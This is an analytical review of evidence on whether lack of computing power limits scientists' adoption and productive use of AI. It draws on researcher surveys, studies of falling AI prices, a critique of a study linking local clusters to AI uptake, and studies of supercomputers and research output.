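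Other survey answers suggest that compute does shape the work. Lack of compute had led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least sometimes, so a shortage seems to change projects more often than it stops them. A larger share of academics than of industry researchers said their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 compute, 238 data and 148 technical staff. If people and data are the real shortages, it is a little odd that compute ranked above data and staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that respondents prefer whatever they can put to the most uses, which would also explain why grants came first. One respondent wanted "30-40 year investments in PEOPLE, not 3-5 year investments in hardware", while another complained that reviewers reject papers for having too few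 experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more.

The survey is also old, since the researchers answered it about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, but only 40% expected it to drive the next decade's. Companies have since bet heavily on compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). But ready-made models have also improved greatly since 2022, so people without a cluster can now do more.

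The survey is still decent evidence that, in 2022, many AI researchers felt the lack of people and data at least as much as the lack of compute. It doesn't show what they would have studied if compute had been free.

### What scientists in other fields report

A September 2023 survey by the journal *Nature* included scientists who use AI without building or studying it, whom Gelles and colleagues left out. *Nature* emailed more than 40,000 scientists, about 5% of whom responded, and also invited readers of its newsletter, according to *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (Dorta-González, López-Puig and colleagues, 2024). In the published results, lack of skills seems to matter far more than lack of computing resources. Bianchini and colleagues quote 80% for the first and 35% for the second.

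The gap is much smaller in the raw data. Of the 1,649 active researchers whom Dorta-González and colleagues analysed, 644 said something was stopping them from using or developing AI as much as they would like. The last column of the table gives the share of the 644 who named each obstacle.

| Obstacle | As quoted by Bianchini and colleagues | Share of the 644, from the counts in Dorta-González and colleagues |
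|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or skilled researchers | 80% | 57% |
| Lack of training resources | 70% | 44% |
| Lack of funding | 50% | 55% |
| Lack of computing resources | 35% | 49% |
| Lack of data | 30% | 46% |

The two columns probably differ because they describe different groups of people. Bianchini and colleagues say their figures come from scientists who had already experimented with AI, whereas 48% of Dorta-González and colleagues' sample did research that directly involved studying or developing it. If this explains the difference, people who build AI name compute as an obstacle considerably more often than people who apply it, and a single ranking of obstacles for all of science means little.

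Dorta-González and colleagues also looked at how often respondents used tools such as ChatGPT. Those who reported too little training used them about 8% less, though the result is marginally significant. A lack of computing resources made no detectable difference. We would expect this, since chatbots hardly depend on the user's own hardware.

A larger and more representative survey comes from Germany. *Who uses AI in research, and for what?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied researchers at the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society, two large research organisations outside the universities. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research − And for What?* (2025) reports that all employees received an invitation in June 2024 and that 6,215 researchers completed the survey. Asked for their top two reasons for limited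 use of AI tools, they most often named legal uncertainty (17.6%), lack of knowledge (17.4%) and a shortage of suitable tools (16.6%).

Chugunova and colleagues tested respondents' skills as well as asking about them. They showed respondents a picture of a visual phenomenon and asked them to write a prompt that would get a language model to identify it. They ran each prompt ten times and counted it as a success if at least one answer was right or suggested uploading the picture. Only 21% of the researchers passed, and those with training in prompting did much better. One puzzle is a limited measure of skill with AI, but the result does show that having a doctorate and a fast connection doesn't guarantee that skill.

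Researchers in other surveys also report a lack of training. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training. Inside Higher Ed reported that more than 60% of nearly 5,000 researchers surveyed by the publisher Wiley named a lack of guidelines and training as a barrier. Among Wiley's first respondents, 81% of those who used AI used ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *Scientists see potential in AI but hesitate to embrace it, survey finds*.

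Most survey respondents who are asked about "AI tools" probably think of a chatbot, which gives them no reason to mention GPUs. The low rank of compute in these surveys is therefore weak evidence about the scientists who train models or run them on large datasets.

Evidence on how obstacles differ between disciplines is scarce. Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* covers one field, where the main barriers were doubts about accuracy and uncertainty about good practice. Only 14% of respondents had used a language model or tool made for biomedicine, although over half were strongly interested in one. Wiley's figures by field, reported by eWeek, cover only willingness, with 44% of researchers in computer science and 38% in medicine inclined to adopt AI early. Britain's first National AI in Research Survey may provide a proper comparison. RAND Europe's *AI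 in research* describes plans to ask researchers in many disciplines and at all career stages what helps or hinders their use of several kinds of AI.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, conclude that the bottleneck for scientists who use AI is moving towards physical experiments and validation. They combined usage data from Gemini with a survey of scientists, which covered 637 people, all in the United States or Britain, according to Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking what AI had produced.

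In a laboratory science, this is a strong argument against buying more GPUs, because a faster model only adds to the ideas waiting to be tested at the bench. The argument is weaker in AI research, where the experiments run on GPUs. If AI helps computer scientists come up with hypotheses faster, they will need more compute to test them. Most of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates.

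### The argument from falling prices

Even researchers who are short of compute today may not be short for long, because the cost of using AI is falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, which brings it to roughly a thirteenth of its starting level after a year.

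One of their examples uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for $0.0004 a question. At those prices, the cost of putting 100,000 such questions to a model would have fallen from about $30,000, enough to require a grant application, to about $40, which petty cash could cover.

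Roodman and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, say their numbers should not be taken as exact. The price decline also slows with time, from 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a given level to 32% two years later.

An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell somewhat more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year for the models with the best combinations of price and performance. It calculated cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token, which accounts for models that charge less per token but use more of them. After trying to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the study attributes about a factor of three a year to better algorithms. These algorithmic gains should matter most to a university with its own cluster, because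 they let the same GPUs do more each year.

However, researchers usually want better performance than last year's. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark had stayed level or risen despite the falling prices, because newer models are larger and produce much more text as they reason. Testing some models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, cost thousands of dollars. They warn that such costs burden small academic groups, especially when a study has to compare many models.

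Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from the neuroscience software consultancy CatalystNeuro, applies the paradox to language models and argues that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it. Company spending fits this so far, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. That may not last, as Phillips (2026) wrote in *The AI boom has a new complication* that the recent drop in token prices raised questions about supposedly bottomless demand for computing power. Company spending is also only indirect evidence of what academics need.

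Cheaper AI solves the problem mainly for researchers whose tasks have a fixed standard. A political scientist who wants to sort speeches by topic can stop upgrading once a cheap model sorts them accurately enough, and from then on the cost only falls. But a computer scientist who studies the faults of the newest models has to keep paying for them as they come out. The price studies also cover only the cost of getting answers from finished models, not the cost of training new ones.

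## Does a local cluster predict which scientists take up AI?

A lack of compute and a lack of skills are hard to tell apart in surveys of obstacles, so another approach is to look at what scientists have published. If access to a cluster matters, scientists who work near one should be more likely to start using AI than similar scientists who don't.

Bianchini and colleagues tested this among "domain scientists", researchers across the sciences whose own subject is something other than AI. They concluded that computing resources make a difference in only a few fields, such as chemistry and medicine. In chemistry, a nearby cluster mainly predicts who starts using AI, while in medicine it predicts only who keeps using it. These estimates are narrower than the conclusion, which suggests that chemists and medical researchers need clusters and most other scientists can manage without them.

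The estimates below come from the February 2024 preprint. Bianchini's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the paper as under revision for *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in May 2025, and according to Pelletier's *Published Papers* it came out there later that year. The conclusion about chemistry and medicine in the abstract is unchanged, but the revision may have changed the numbers.

### How the study compares scientists

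The data come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, and cover papers from 1980 to 2020. Bianchini and colleagues used a list of keywords to identify papers involving AI. Their two outcomes were first use, meaning a scientist's first AI paper, and re-use, meaning any later one. They studied first use between 2012 and 2020, so their results describe the years before chatbots, when a scientist who wanted to use AI more often had to train a model or find someone who could.

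The study pairs each scientist who took up AI with a similar one who did not, giving 23,918 pairs for first use and 13,211 for re-use. Comparing all AI users with all other scientists would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in field, age or output, and any of these could be related to working near a cluster.

A statistical model called a conditional logit then looks for the characteristics that distinguish the AI user from the other member of the pair. It gives each scientist a score by multiplying each characteristic by a coefficient and adding up the results. If the pair consists of scientists A and B, the model's probability that A is the AI user is

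P(A is the user) = exp(score of A) / [exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)]

where exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. The software chooses the coefficients that make the real AI users as likely as possible under this formula.

For first use of AI in chemistry, the study estimates a coefficient of 0.268 for having a cluster nearby. Suppose chemists A and B are alike except that only A has a nearby cluster, and exactly one of them used AI. The odds that it was A are exp(0.268), or about 1.31 to 1. This number is the odds ratio, the factor by which a cluster multiplies the odds. Odds of 1.31 to 1 are a probability of 57%, so you would be right 57% of the time by guessing A, compared with 50% if you didn't know which chemist had the cluster.

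The effect on a whole field depends on how common AI is in that field. If 2% of chemists without a cluster started using AI in a given year, an odds ratio of 1.31 would imply that about 2.6% of those with one did. The 2% can't be estimated from the study, because the matching fixes the share of AI users at half.

The evidence on clusters comes from many fewer than the full 23,918 pairs, because only pairs in which one scientist has a cluster and the other lacks one are informative. When both have one, it adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out. About 72% of the sample had a cluster, so if one scientist's access were unrelated to the other's, about 40% of pairs, or some 9,600, would differ.

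### All fields together

When Bianchini and colleagues included only institutional factors, such as a university's citation record, the coefficient for a cluster was 0.065, with a standard error of 0.021. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance from one sample to another. An estimate more than about two standard errors from zero is hard to attribute to chance, and this one is about three standard errors away. The odds ratio is 1.07, so the effect is small even in this model.

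The link between having a local cluster and taking up AI disappeared in the full model, which also accounts for the scientists' own histories and their collaborators. The coefficient fell to 0.001, with a standard error of 0.024. The 95% interval for the odds ratio (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) runs from 0.96 to 1.05.

One explanation is that clusters never mattered much and tend to be in places where scientists also have collaborators who know AI. If so, the full model correctly removes the effect. But a cluster may also attract those collaborators, or give local scientists a reason to learn AI and then help their neighbours. In that case, holding collaborators constant removes part of the cluster's real benefit, which a university deciding whether to buy one would need to count. The study can't tell these explanations apart because it doesn't follow places before and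 after they got a cluster.

An average near zero can also hide differences between fields. The combined estimate gives more weight to fields with more data. For first use of AI, the medical data are precise enough to count about five times as much as the chemistry data, so even a fairly large effect in chemistry would barely change the combined estimate.

### Starting in chemistry and continuing in medicine

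Bianchini and colleagues also ran the model separately for each field. The table gives some of their coefficients for a nearby cluster, with the odds ratios and intervals calculated from them.

| Outcome and field | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use, chemistry | 0.268 (0.087) | 1.31 | 1.10 to 1.55 |
| First use, physics | 0.108 (0.104) | 1.11 | 0.91 to 1.37 |
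| First use, medicine | −0.029 (0.038) | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1.05 |
| Re-use, chemistry | 0.184 (0.105) | 1.20 | 0.98 to 1.48 |
| Re-use, medicine | 0.139 (0.047) | 1.15 | 1.05 to 1.26 |
| Re-use, biology | −0.069 (0.051) | 0.93 | 0.84 to 1.03 |
| Re-use, physics | −0.105 (0.116) | 0.90 | 0.72 to 1.13 |

For first use, the coefficients in the other fields were 0.004 in biology, 0.083 in psychology and −0.169 in materials science.

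Chemists near a cluster have about 31% higher odds of publishing a first AI paper, with a plausible range of 10% to 55%. The estimate for re-use is smaller and its interval includes an odds ratio of 1 (no difference), so on its own it doesn't show that clusters help chemists continue using AI. It doesn't show that the effect fades either, because the two chemistry coefficients differ by 0.084, well within what chance would produce.

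In medicine, by contrast, having a local cluster made no detectable difference to whether researchers started using AI. The confidence interval includes at most a small benefit, at least for access as the study measured it. The odds of using AI again were about 15% higher with a cluster. The coefficients for starting and re-use differ by 0.168, or about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the samples as independent. This is fairly good evidence that clusters in medicine are associated with continuing to use AI rather than with starting.

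That pattern is plausible, since a medical team could try AI on a small set of patient records and need a bigger machine only for a larger project, whereas chemists were often already running simulations on clusters. The coefficients don't establish either explanation, and the one about chemistry fits poorly with the result for materials science, where researchers run many of the same simulations but the estimate for first use is negative.

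The differences are also small when expressed as numbers of scientists. In a model with no other variables, a coefficient of 0.268 with a standard error of 0.087 would correspond to about 540 chemistry pairs in which only one scientist had a cluster, with the AI user having it in 305 pairs and the other scientist in 233. The medical result for re-use would correspond to about 1,820 such pairs, split roughly 973 to 847. These are not actual counts, because the real model has many other variables. They do show that the chemistry result could change noticeably if the cluster data were wrong for a few dozen chemists and the errors happened to fall in the same direction.

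### Whether chance could explain the results

Six fields and two outcomes make twelve tests, so at least one may well look significant by chance. If clusters had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve passed the usual 5% threshold.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no effect. The correction raises it from about 0.002 to 0.025 for first use in chemistry, and from about 0.003 to 0.037 for re-use in medicine. Both stay below 0.05 even under this strict correction, which counts in the study's favour.

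However, the medical result would lose statistical significance if its standard error were just 3% larger, and the chemistry result would if its standard error were 8% larger. The true uncertainty may be larger because the study measured clusters by city. Everyone in a city gets the same value, including any error in it, so a thousand scientists in one city provide much less information about clusters than a thousand scientists in a thousand cities. The overall standard error of 0.021 is close to what 9,600 independent pairs would give, so the calculation probably doesn't account for scientists sharing a city's value.

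### Whether the fields really differ

The claim that clusters matter in some fields and not in others needs a separate test, because a significant result in chemistry and a nonsignificant one in physics don't establish a difference between the two. The physics result could be nonsignificant simply because its estimate is imprecise, and its interval for first use, from 0.91 to 1.37, includes the chemistry estimate of 1.31.

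The right test divides the difference between the two coefficients by the standard error of that difference. For first use in chemistry and physics, the difference is 0.268 − 0.108 = 0.160, and its standard error is √(0.087² + 0.104²), or about 0.136. This gives a z-score of about 1.2, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The study therefore hasn't established that a cluster matters more for chemists than for physicists.

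The contrast between chemistry and biology is stronger, with a z-score of about 2.8, and the one between chemistry and medicine is stronger still, at about 3.1. However, six fields form 15 pairs, and nobody chose these pairs in advance. If we correct for all 15 comparisons, the contrast with medicine remains statistically significant, but the one with biology narrowly misses the threshold.

For re-use, medicine and biology differ by three standard errors, and this difference also remains significant after correcting for the 15 pairwise comparisons. The estimates for medicine and chemistry are too close to distinguish. Physics is again hard to rank because its re-use estimate is negative but very uncertain.

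The study offers decent evidence that local clusters predicted different outcomes in chemistry, medicine and biology. It can't rank all the sciences by how much they depend on clusters. Physics is among the unknowns. The study found no significant result there, but funders shouldn't conclude that physicists have no use for a cluster.

### How the study measured access to a cluster

The largest weakness is the cluster variable. No worldwide register of university clusters goes back to 2012, so Bianchini and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI tool that answers questions by searching the web, to check whether each of roughly 12,500 cities had an HPC facility. When the tool found no information, they counted the city as having no facility.

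Whether there is a cluster in a scientist's town shows very little about what the scientist could use. A scientist at a small college counts as having a cluster if a university across town owns one, even if the college's staff can't log in. A scientist in a remote town counts as having none, even with a large allocation at a national facility. The variable also doesn't record the machine's size, so an old campus system with a few dozen processors counts the same as MareNostrum 5. It doesn't record whether the machine had GPUs either, which is a serious gap in a study of AI.

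The study also doesn't record when each cluster was installed. Perplexity launched in late 2022, after the last papers in the sample, so it could have answered yes for a city whose cluster arrived years after the scientist's first AI paper. The study doesn't show whether anyone in the sample ever ran a job on the local cluster, either.

Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose a cluster multiplies the odds of using AI by 1.5, and 60% of scientists who don't use AI have access to one. Then about 69% of AI users have access. If the data misrecord access for one scientist in five, regardless of who has a cluster or uses AI, the recorded shares would be 56% for non-users and about 62% for users, and the odds ratio would drop from 1.5 to about 1.26. Some scientists with a cluster are now counted as lacking one, and some without are counted as having one, so the two groups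 look more alike than they are, and with enough errors any effect would shrink towards nothing.

Broad definitions have a similar result. If only clusters with GPUs help with AI, a variable that also counts clusters without them will average useful machines with useless ones. The keywords are also too broad, because they count a paper that trained a large neural network the same way as one that ran a small model on a laptop.

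The narrow interval for first use in medicine indicates that working in a city with a reported cluster made little difference, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from having 16 GPUs in the same building. The chemistry effect, if real, may be larger than 31%.

Errors that aren't random can have the opposite effect. The search tool was probably more likely to find nothing for cities whose universities put little online, or little in English. Many of those universities will also be poor or do little research. A yes may then partly reflect how rich and prominent the local universities are, and scientists at rich universities may take up AI for reasons other than having a local cluster. The full model includes an institution's citation record and its history of AI publications, which reduces this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

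Wealth alone probably doesn't explain the link in chemistry, because we would expect its effect to appear in most fields. Biology and medicine show no link between a local cluster and first use of AI, even though their estimates are among the most precise. An explanation specific to chemistry might be that cities with clusters also tend to have large chemical or drug companies whose staff work with university chemists. Or universities may have bought clusters because their chemists already wanted to use AI.

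Usage records from the clusters would be a much better measure, because they show who had an account, when, and how many hours they used.

### Clusters compared with collaborators

The stronger predictors of AI uptake in the study were what Bianchini and colleagues call a "taste for exploration" and having collaborators who were computer scientists, had AI experience or were early-career researchers. Scientists were also more likely to take up AI if their institution had highly cited research and a record of publishing on AI. Most of these factors also predicted re-use.

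The paper overstates one of these effects. The coefficient for collaborators with AI experience is 0.774, and a footnote calculates the effect of having 10% more of them as exp(0.774 × 1.1), or about 2.3. This would mean that having 10% more such collaborators more than doubled a scientist's odds of using AI.

The footnote's formula is wrong because the model uses the logarithm of the number of AI-experienced collaborators. A 10% increase therefore adds the logarithm of 1.1, about 0.095, rather than 1.1, and the correct factor is 1.1 raised to the power 0.774, or about 1.08. With no increase at all, the footnote's formula gives exp(0.774 × 1), which would more than double the odds. The figure of 2.3 is the effect of having about three times as many AI-experienced collaborators.

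The mistake affects only the interpretation, and the coefficient is still substantial. Doubling the number of AI-experienced collaborators multiplies the odds by about 1.7. By the same calculation, the chemistry result for a cluster is equivalent to having about 41% more of these collaborators. The comparison is rough because it uses an estimate for chemistry and one for all fields, but it makes the cluster look far less trivial than the figure of 2.3 suggests.

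Even the corrected comparison is biased towards collaborators over computing power. Publication records show fairly accurately who has written papers with whom, while the cluster variable is a guess about the computing power available in a city. When two related factors both affect an outcome and one is measured much better than the other, a model tends to attribute some of the poorly measured factor's effect to the well-measured one. Scientists near a good cluster probably do have more collaborators who know AI, so part of the 0.774 could be the effect of computing power.

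Scientists also choose their collaborators. A biologist who is already curious about AI may seek out computer scientists and write a more conventional paper with them first. The collaboration would then predict the later AI paper without having caused the interest. Bianchini and colleagues instead favour the explanation that collaborators pass on about-knowledge, a rough sense of what AI can do.

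This is plausible, but the co-author may simply do the programming. The difference matters to a university deciding what to pay for. Short courses and seminars could do a lot of good at little cost if scientists mainly lack knowledge about AI, but the university needs to hire people if they mainly lack someone to write and run the code. It would help to check whether the experienced collaborator is also an author of the scientist's first AI paper. A scientist who later publishes AI work without that collaborator has probably learned something from them, while one who never does may have relied on them to do the work.

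## Does more computing power produce more or different research?

A cluster could change what scientists produce even if it doesn't affect whether they take up AI. More computing power might let them publish more papers, write papers that others cite more, or choose topics they would otherwise have avoided. One of these outcomes can change without the others. For example, a group that gets twice as many GPUs may write the same number of papers but about larger models, so a study that only counts papers would show no benefit.

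The best evidence, from users of American supercomputers, suggests that more computing time leads researchers to publish more papers and study somewhat less common topics, but does not increase citations for the average paper. Most of these users ran simulations, so the results may not apply to AI.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Universities with supercomputers publish more than those without, but the supercomputers may not be the cause. A chemistry department with a long record of good simulations can make a better case for a new machine, so good research also leads to more compute. A rich university can afford both supercomputers and leading researchers, which would produce the same pattern even if the machines had no effect on publication.

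Selection is also a problem, because publications only show the projects that researchers had enough computing power to finish. Suppose ten groups each want to train a model on 64 GPUs, but only two have that many, so the other eight each do a different project on four GPUs instead. If each group publishes one paper, a survey of the papers will show that the typical project used four GPUs and that the well-equipped groups published no more than the rest, but not that eight groups gave up the project they first wanted to do.

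Peer review can also hide a benefit of computing power. If a conference accepts papers for either a clever idea or a large experiment, the accepted papers that used few GPUs will tend to have the cleverer ideas, because they were unlikely to be accepted for their experiments. GPUs will then look less useful among accepted papers than they were among all submissions.

### American universities on the TOP500

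Apon, Ngo and colleagues (2010), in *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, studied about 200 universities, roughly half of which had appeared at least once on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. They counted how many of the twice-yearly lists from 1993 to 2007 included each university. This count had a correlation of 0.67 with the university's funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.41 with its number of publications. The correlation with funding from the National Institutes of Health was only 0.20, which is unsurprising because few medical researchers used supercomputers at the time.

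They then compared each university with its own average over the years, which removes lasting differences between universities, such as size. An increase of one point in a university's TOP500 score was associated with about $2.4 million more NSF funding and 60 more publications in the same year. A year later, there was no clear difference. After two years, the estimates were $3.1 million less funding and 63 fewer publications.

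Apon and colleagues advise universities to invest steadily in supercomputers because the benefits fade quickly, but their estimates give this advice little support. A university that keeps a higher score experiences all three effects every year. Together, these add up to a loss of about $2 million a year in funding and a gain of about ten publications a year, and the gain is small compared with the margin of error on each estimate. Part of the first-year jump in funding may also have been the grant for the machine itself, since the NSF helps universities to buy supercomputers.

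The study uses student numbers to correct statistically for two-way causation between publications and funding, but it doesn't address the possibility that already successful universities are more likely to acquire supercomputers.

### Which disciplines benefit

Totals for a whole university also combine departments that depend on supercomputers with departments that never use them. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) therefore compares departments within eight disciplines. Its department data come from a national survey of American universities in 2005–06. It counts a department as having local HPC if its university appeared on the TOP500 between 2000 and 2006. The results concern HPC in general, and the data come from years before deep learning made GPUs important to AI.

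The study measures "technical efficiency", which is how much a department produces compared with the most it could produce from the same inputs. The inputs are the number of faculty and the average admission-test scores of new graduate students. The outputs are the year's publications and PhDs. If a department has inputs x and outputs y, its score is

λ = the smallest number for which outputs of y/λ are achievable with inputs x

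A department's score compares its output with what the best-performing departments in the data show is achievable with the same staff and students. A department that publishes 30 papers and awards 6 PhDs, when it could manage 60 papers and 12 PhDs, scores 0.5. A department that already does as well as possible scores 1.

A department can produce more research without becoming more efficient, for example if a supercomputer helps the university recruit ten more chemists who publish at the same rate as their colleagues.

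The table compares departments with and without local HPC. The sizes of the gains in chemistry and civil engineering come from HPCwire, a trade publication that reported on the study.

| Discipline | Efficiency of departments with local HPC |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | About twice as high |
| Civil and environmental engineering | About 35% higher |
| Physics | Higher, by a smaller margin |
| History | Slightly higher |
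| Ecology and evolutionary biology | Higher by one method of estimation, no clear difference by another |
| English | No clear difference |
| Computer science | Lower, after correction for bias |
| Economics | Lower |

The gains in chemistry, physics and civil engineering are unsurprising, since researchers in these fields run large simulations. Chemistry also stood out in Bianchini and colleagues' study of who adopts AI. However, both studies measure access by whether a high-performance computer is nearby, and neither shows who used it.

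The result for history is harder to believe. Apon and colleagues note that some historians had begun to use HPC to analyse digitised texts and satellite positioning data, but probably too few did so in 2005 to make the whole discipline more efficient. The result may be due to chance. In most disciplines, the study could assume that a mixture of two departments' inputs and outputs was also achievable, which makes the best possible performance easier to estimate. The data for history contradicted this assumption, so the study had to use a method that needs much more data and bases its final test on only about the square root of the number of departments. There were over a hundred history departments, but the test used seven with local HPC and nine without. Apon and colleagues accept that the result could therefore be spurious.

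The other possible explanation is that universities with supercomputers also have more money, better libraries and lighter teaching loads, none of which the study measures. Apon and colleagues chose their disciplines mainly for the amount of data available, but also to check whether the results were believable. History has little use for supercomputers, so its gain fails that check. Whatever improved the results for history could also have improved them for physics, which the study analysed with the same small-sample method and which also showed a fairly small gain, but it is less likely to account for a doubling in chemistry.

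University wealth can't fully explain the results either, because it should also have helped computer science and economics. Apon and colleagues suggest that a local supercomputer leads computer scientists to build experimental systems or work with other disciplines, instead of doing more theoretical research. A group that spends two years building software that chemists rely on may publish fewer papers and would look inefficient in this study.

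The study also has a bias in the other direction, because it counts a university with the world's 501st fastest machine as having no supercomputer. This tends to make any real benefit look smaller. The study doesn't establish the net effect of these errors, and Apon and colleagues say their method can't test whether universities get supercomputers because their research is already strong.

### Following universities over time

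A stronger design compares the same universities before and after they gain access to HPC. *Powering Innovation* (Wang, Huynh and Tang, 2026) does this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a university's output rises from 1,000 papers to 1,300 after it gets a computing platform, while output at similar universities without one rises from 1,000 to 1,200. The method uses the increase of 200 papers at the other universities as an estimate of the growth that would have happened anyway, and attributes the remaining 100 to the platform.

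Wang and colleagues found that universities with a platform became significantly more efficient at turning resources into research, though the gain varied with region, ranking and type of university. They attribute the gain to better research, a wider range of activities, and success in attracting and training leading researchers.

This comparison accounts for lasting differences between universities, such as wealth, but it assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That assumption would fail if a university bought a computing platform because it was already expanding its science departments. The finding about leading researchers also matters to national funders. If a platform attracts a leading chemist from another university, one university gains what the other loses and the country may be no better off, whereas training new researchers adds to the country's total.

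*Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions* (Smith, Gemmill and colleagues, 2025) models universities with a production function, which economists use to relate a factory's output to its capital and labour. Here the capital is the total speed of a university's central computers, and the labour is the pay of the staff who run them and help researchers. The data cover between 8 and 25 years at each of five large American research universities.

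Across the five universities, an extra 100 teraflops (100 trillion operations a second) was associated with about 20 more publications a year and $3 million more in research spending. An extra $100,000 in staff pay was associated with 137 more publications and $14.5 million more in research spending. Staff pay accounted for 40% of the variation in publications, and computing speed for 14%.

These figures can't be the effects of hiring staff or buying machines, although they seem to support the view that people matter more. A salary of $100,000 pays for about one member of staff, and it is hard to see how one person could add 137 papers a year. A hundred teraflops takes only a few modern GPUs. More likely, universities that do more research publish more papers and also employ more computing staff. Research output and computing also both grow over time, so they would rise together even if neither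 affected the other.

The advantage of staff over machines is also doubtful. Computing speed grows exponentially as chips improve, while the number of papers grows more steadily, so staff pay would probably fit a straight-line model better than computing speed even if staff and machines were equally useful.

Smith and colleagues have no comparison group, so they can estimate what would have happened with less computing only from the regression line. They also use the relationship in reverse, to work out how much computing a university needs for the research it does. Among 28 universities in a separate survey, the average was 11.5 teraflops for every $1 million of research spending. The reverse use is probably the better one, because it lets a university see whether it has unusually little computing for its size without assuming that more would increase its output.

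### The return on a national supercomputer

Evaluating a single machine requires comparing it with what would have happened without it. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025) reports on an evaluation of a British national supercomputer that opened in 2021. The consultancy London Economics carried out the evaluation for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which had helped to fund the machine. The evaluation compares ARCHER2 with two alternatives, one in which researchers in the funders' fields have no national machine and one in which the older ARCHER keeps running.

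| | ARCHER2 instead of no machine | ARCHER2 instead of the old ARCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated benefits | £4.27 billion | £2.80 billion |
| Public cost, including research grants | £512 million | £294 million |
| Benefit per £1 | £8.30 | £9.50 |

The evaluation's estimate of the benefits compared with having no machine is highly uncertain, ranging from £4.60 to £24.10 per £1. About 87% of the benefits are spillovers, meaning gains to the wider economy when companies use academic research. Herr estimates these gains but acknowledges that they are very hard to value.

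The larger problem is the treatment of the research grants, which make up £412 million of the £512 million cost. The machine accounts for only about £100 million. In the scenario without ARCHER2, the government saves the grant money and the country loses the research. In reality, the funders would probably have given much of this money to other scientists, whose work would also have had spillovers. If those spillovers were about as large, most of the £8.30 is a return on research in general rather than on the supercomputer.

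A narrower calculation leaves out the spillovers and the grants. It counts benefits such as the savings from not renting cloud computers, and gives £5.20 in benefits for every £1 spent on ARCHER2. This figure is more relevant to the machine's value, though it still depends on assumptions about what its users would have done without it.

The second scenario is closer to a decision governments face, whether to replace an ageing machine. But it may not have been a real option, since the old ARCHER was near the end of its life and might have needed expensive repairs.

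### What researchers do when their time is cut

The most convincing study takes advantage of a shortage at XSEDE, an NSF programme that gave researchers time on supercomputers across the United States until 2022. A committee of experts judged how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Demand always exceeded supply, so staff reduced the recommended amounts with a formula. It considered only two features of a project, the size of the recommendation and the share of its funding that came from the NSF. Two very similar projects could therefore receive different shares of what they needed just because one applied when the machines were busier.

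*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) used these cuts to study 711 projects between 2015 and 2022. It compared projects in the same field that started in the same year, and adjusted for the two features in the formula. This largely avoids reverse causation, because the committee had already accounted for each project's needs and the remaining differences depended mostly on other people's demand. The average project received 90% of the recommended time, but one in ten received 59% or less.

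A project that received ten percentage points more of its recommended computing time produced about 15% more papers, or roughly one more for the average project, which produced 6.4. Going from 80% to 90% of the recommended time, for example, is a 12.5% increase in computing, so the number of papers grew slightly faster than the computing. This is surprising because we would expect researchers to use their first hours on the most productive work. Perhaps the last few hours matter a lot because an unfinished simulation is often useless.

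The counting method may also explain part of the effect. Boudou and McKeon counted only papers that acknowledged XSEDE or that researchers had reported to it. A group whose time was cut may have finished some papers on another machine and had no reason to mention XSEDE. The effect on the group's total number of papers would then be smaller than 15%.

Selection could have the opposite effect. Boudou and McKeon started with 1,063 projects but left out those without a traceable paper, including 230 whose researchers neither reported a paper nor acknowledged XSEDE in one. If cuts had ended some of these projects, the study would leave out the most serious harm. However, projects with larger cuts were no more likely to drop out of the sample, so this probably isn't a major problem.

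Using a database of the main concepts extracted from each paper's abstract, Boudou and McKeon also found that research topics changed with computing time. Researchers who received ten percentage points more of their recommended time worked on concepts that others in XSEDE had studied about 5% less, and each of their papers covered about 5% more concepts. A shortage of time therefore narrows the range of research, perhaps because researchers with more time are more willing to take risks, or perhaps because they already have a prioritized list of projects and extra time lets them get further down it.

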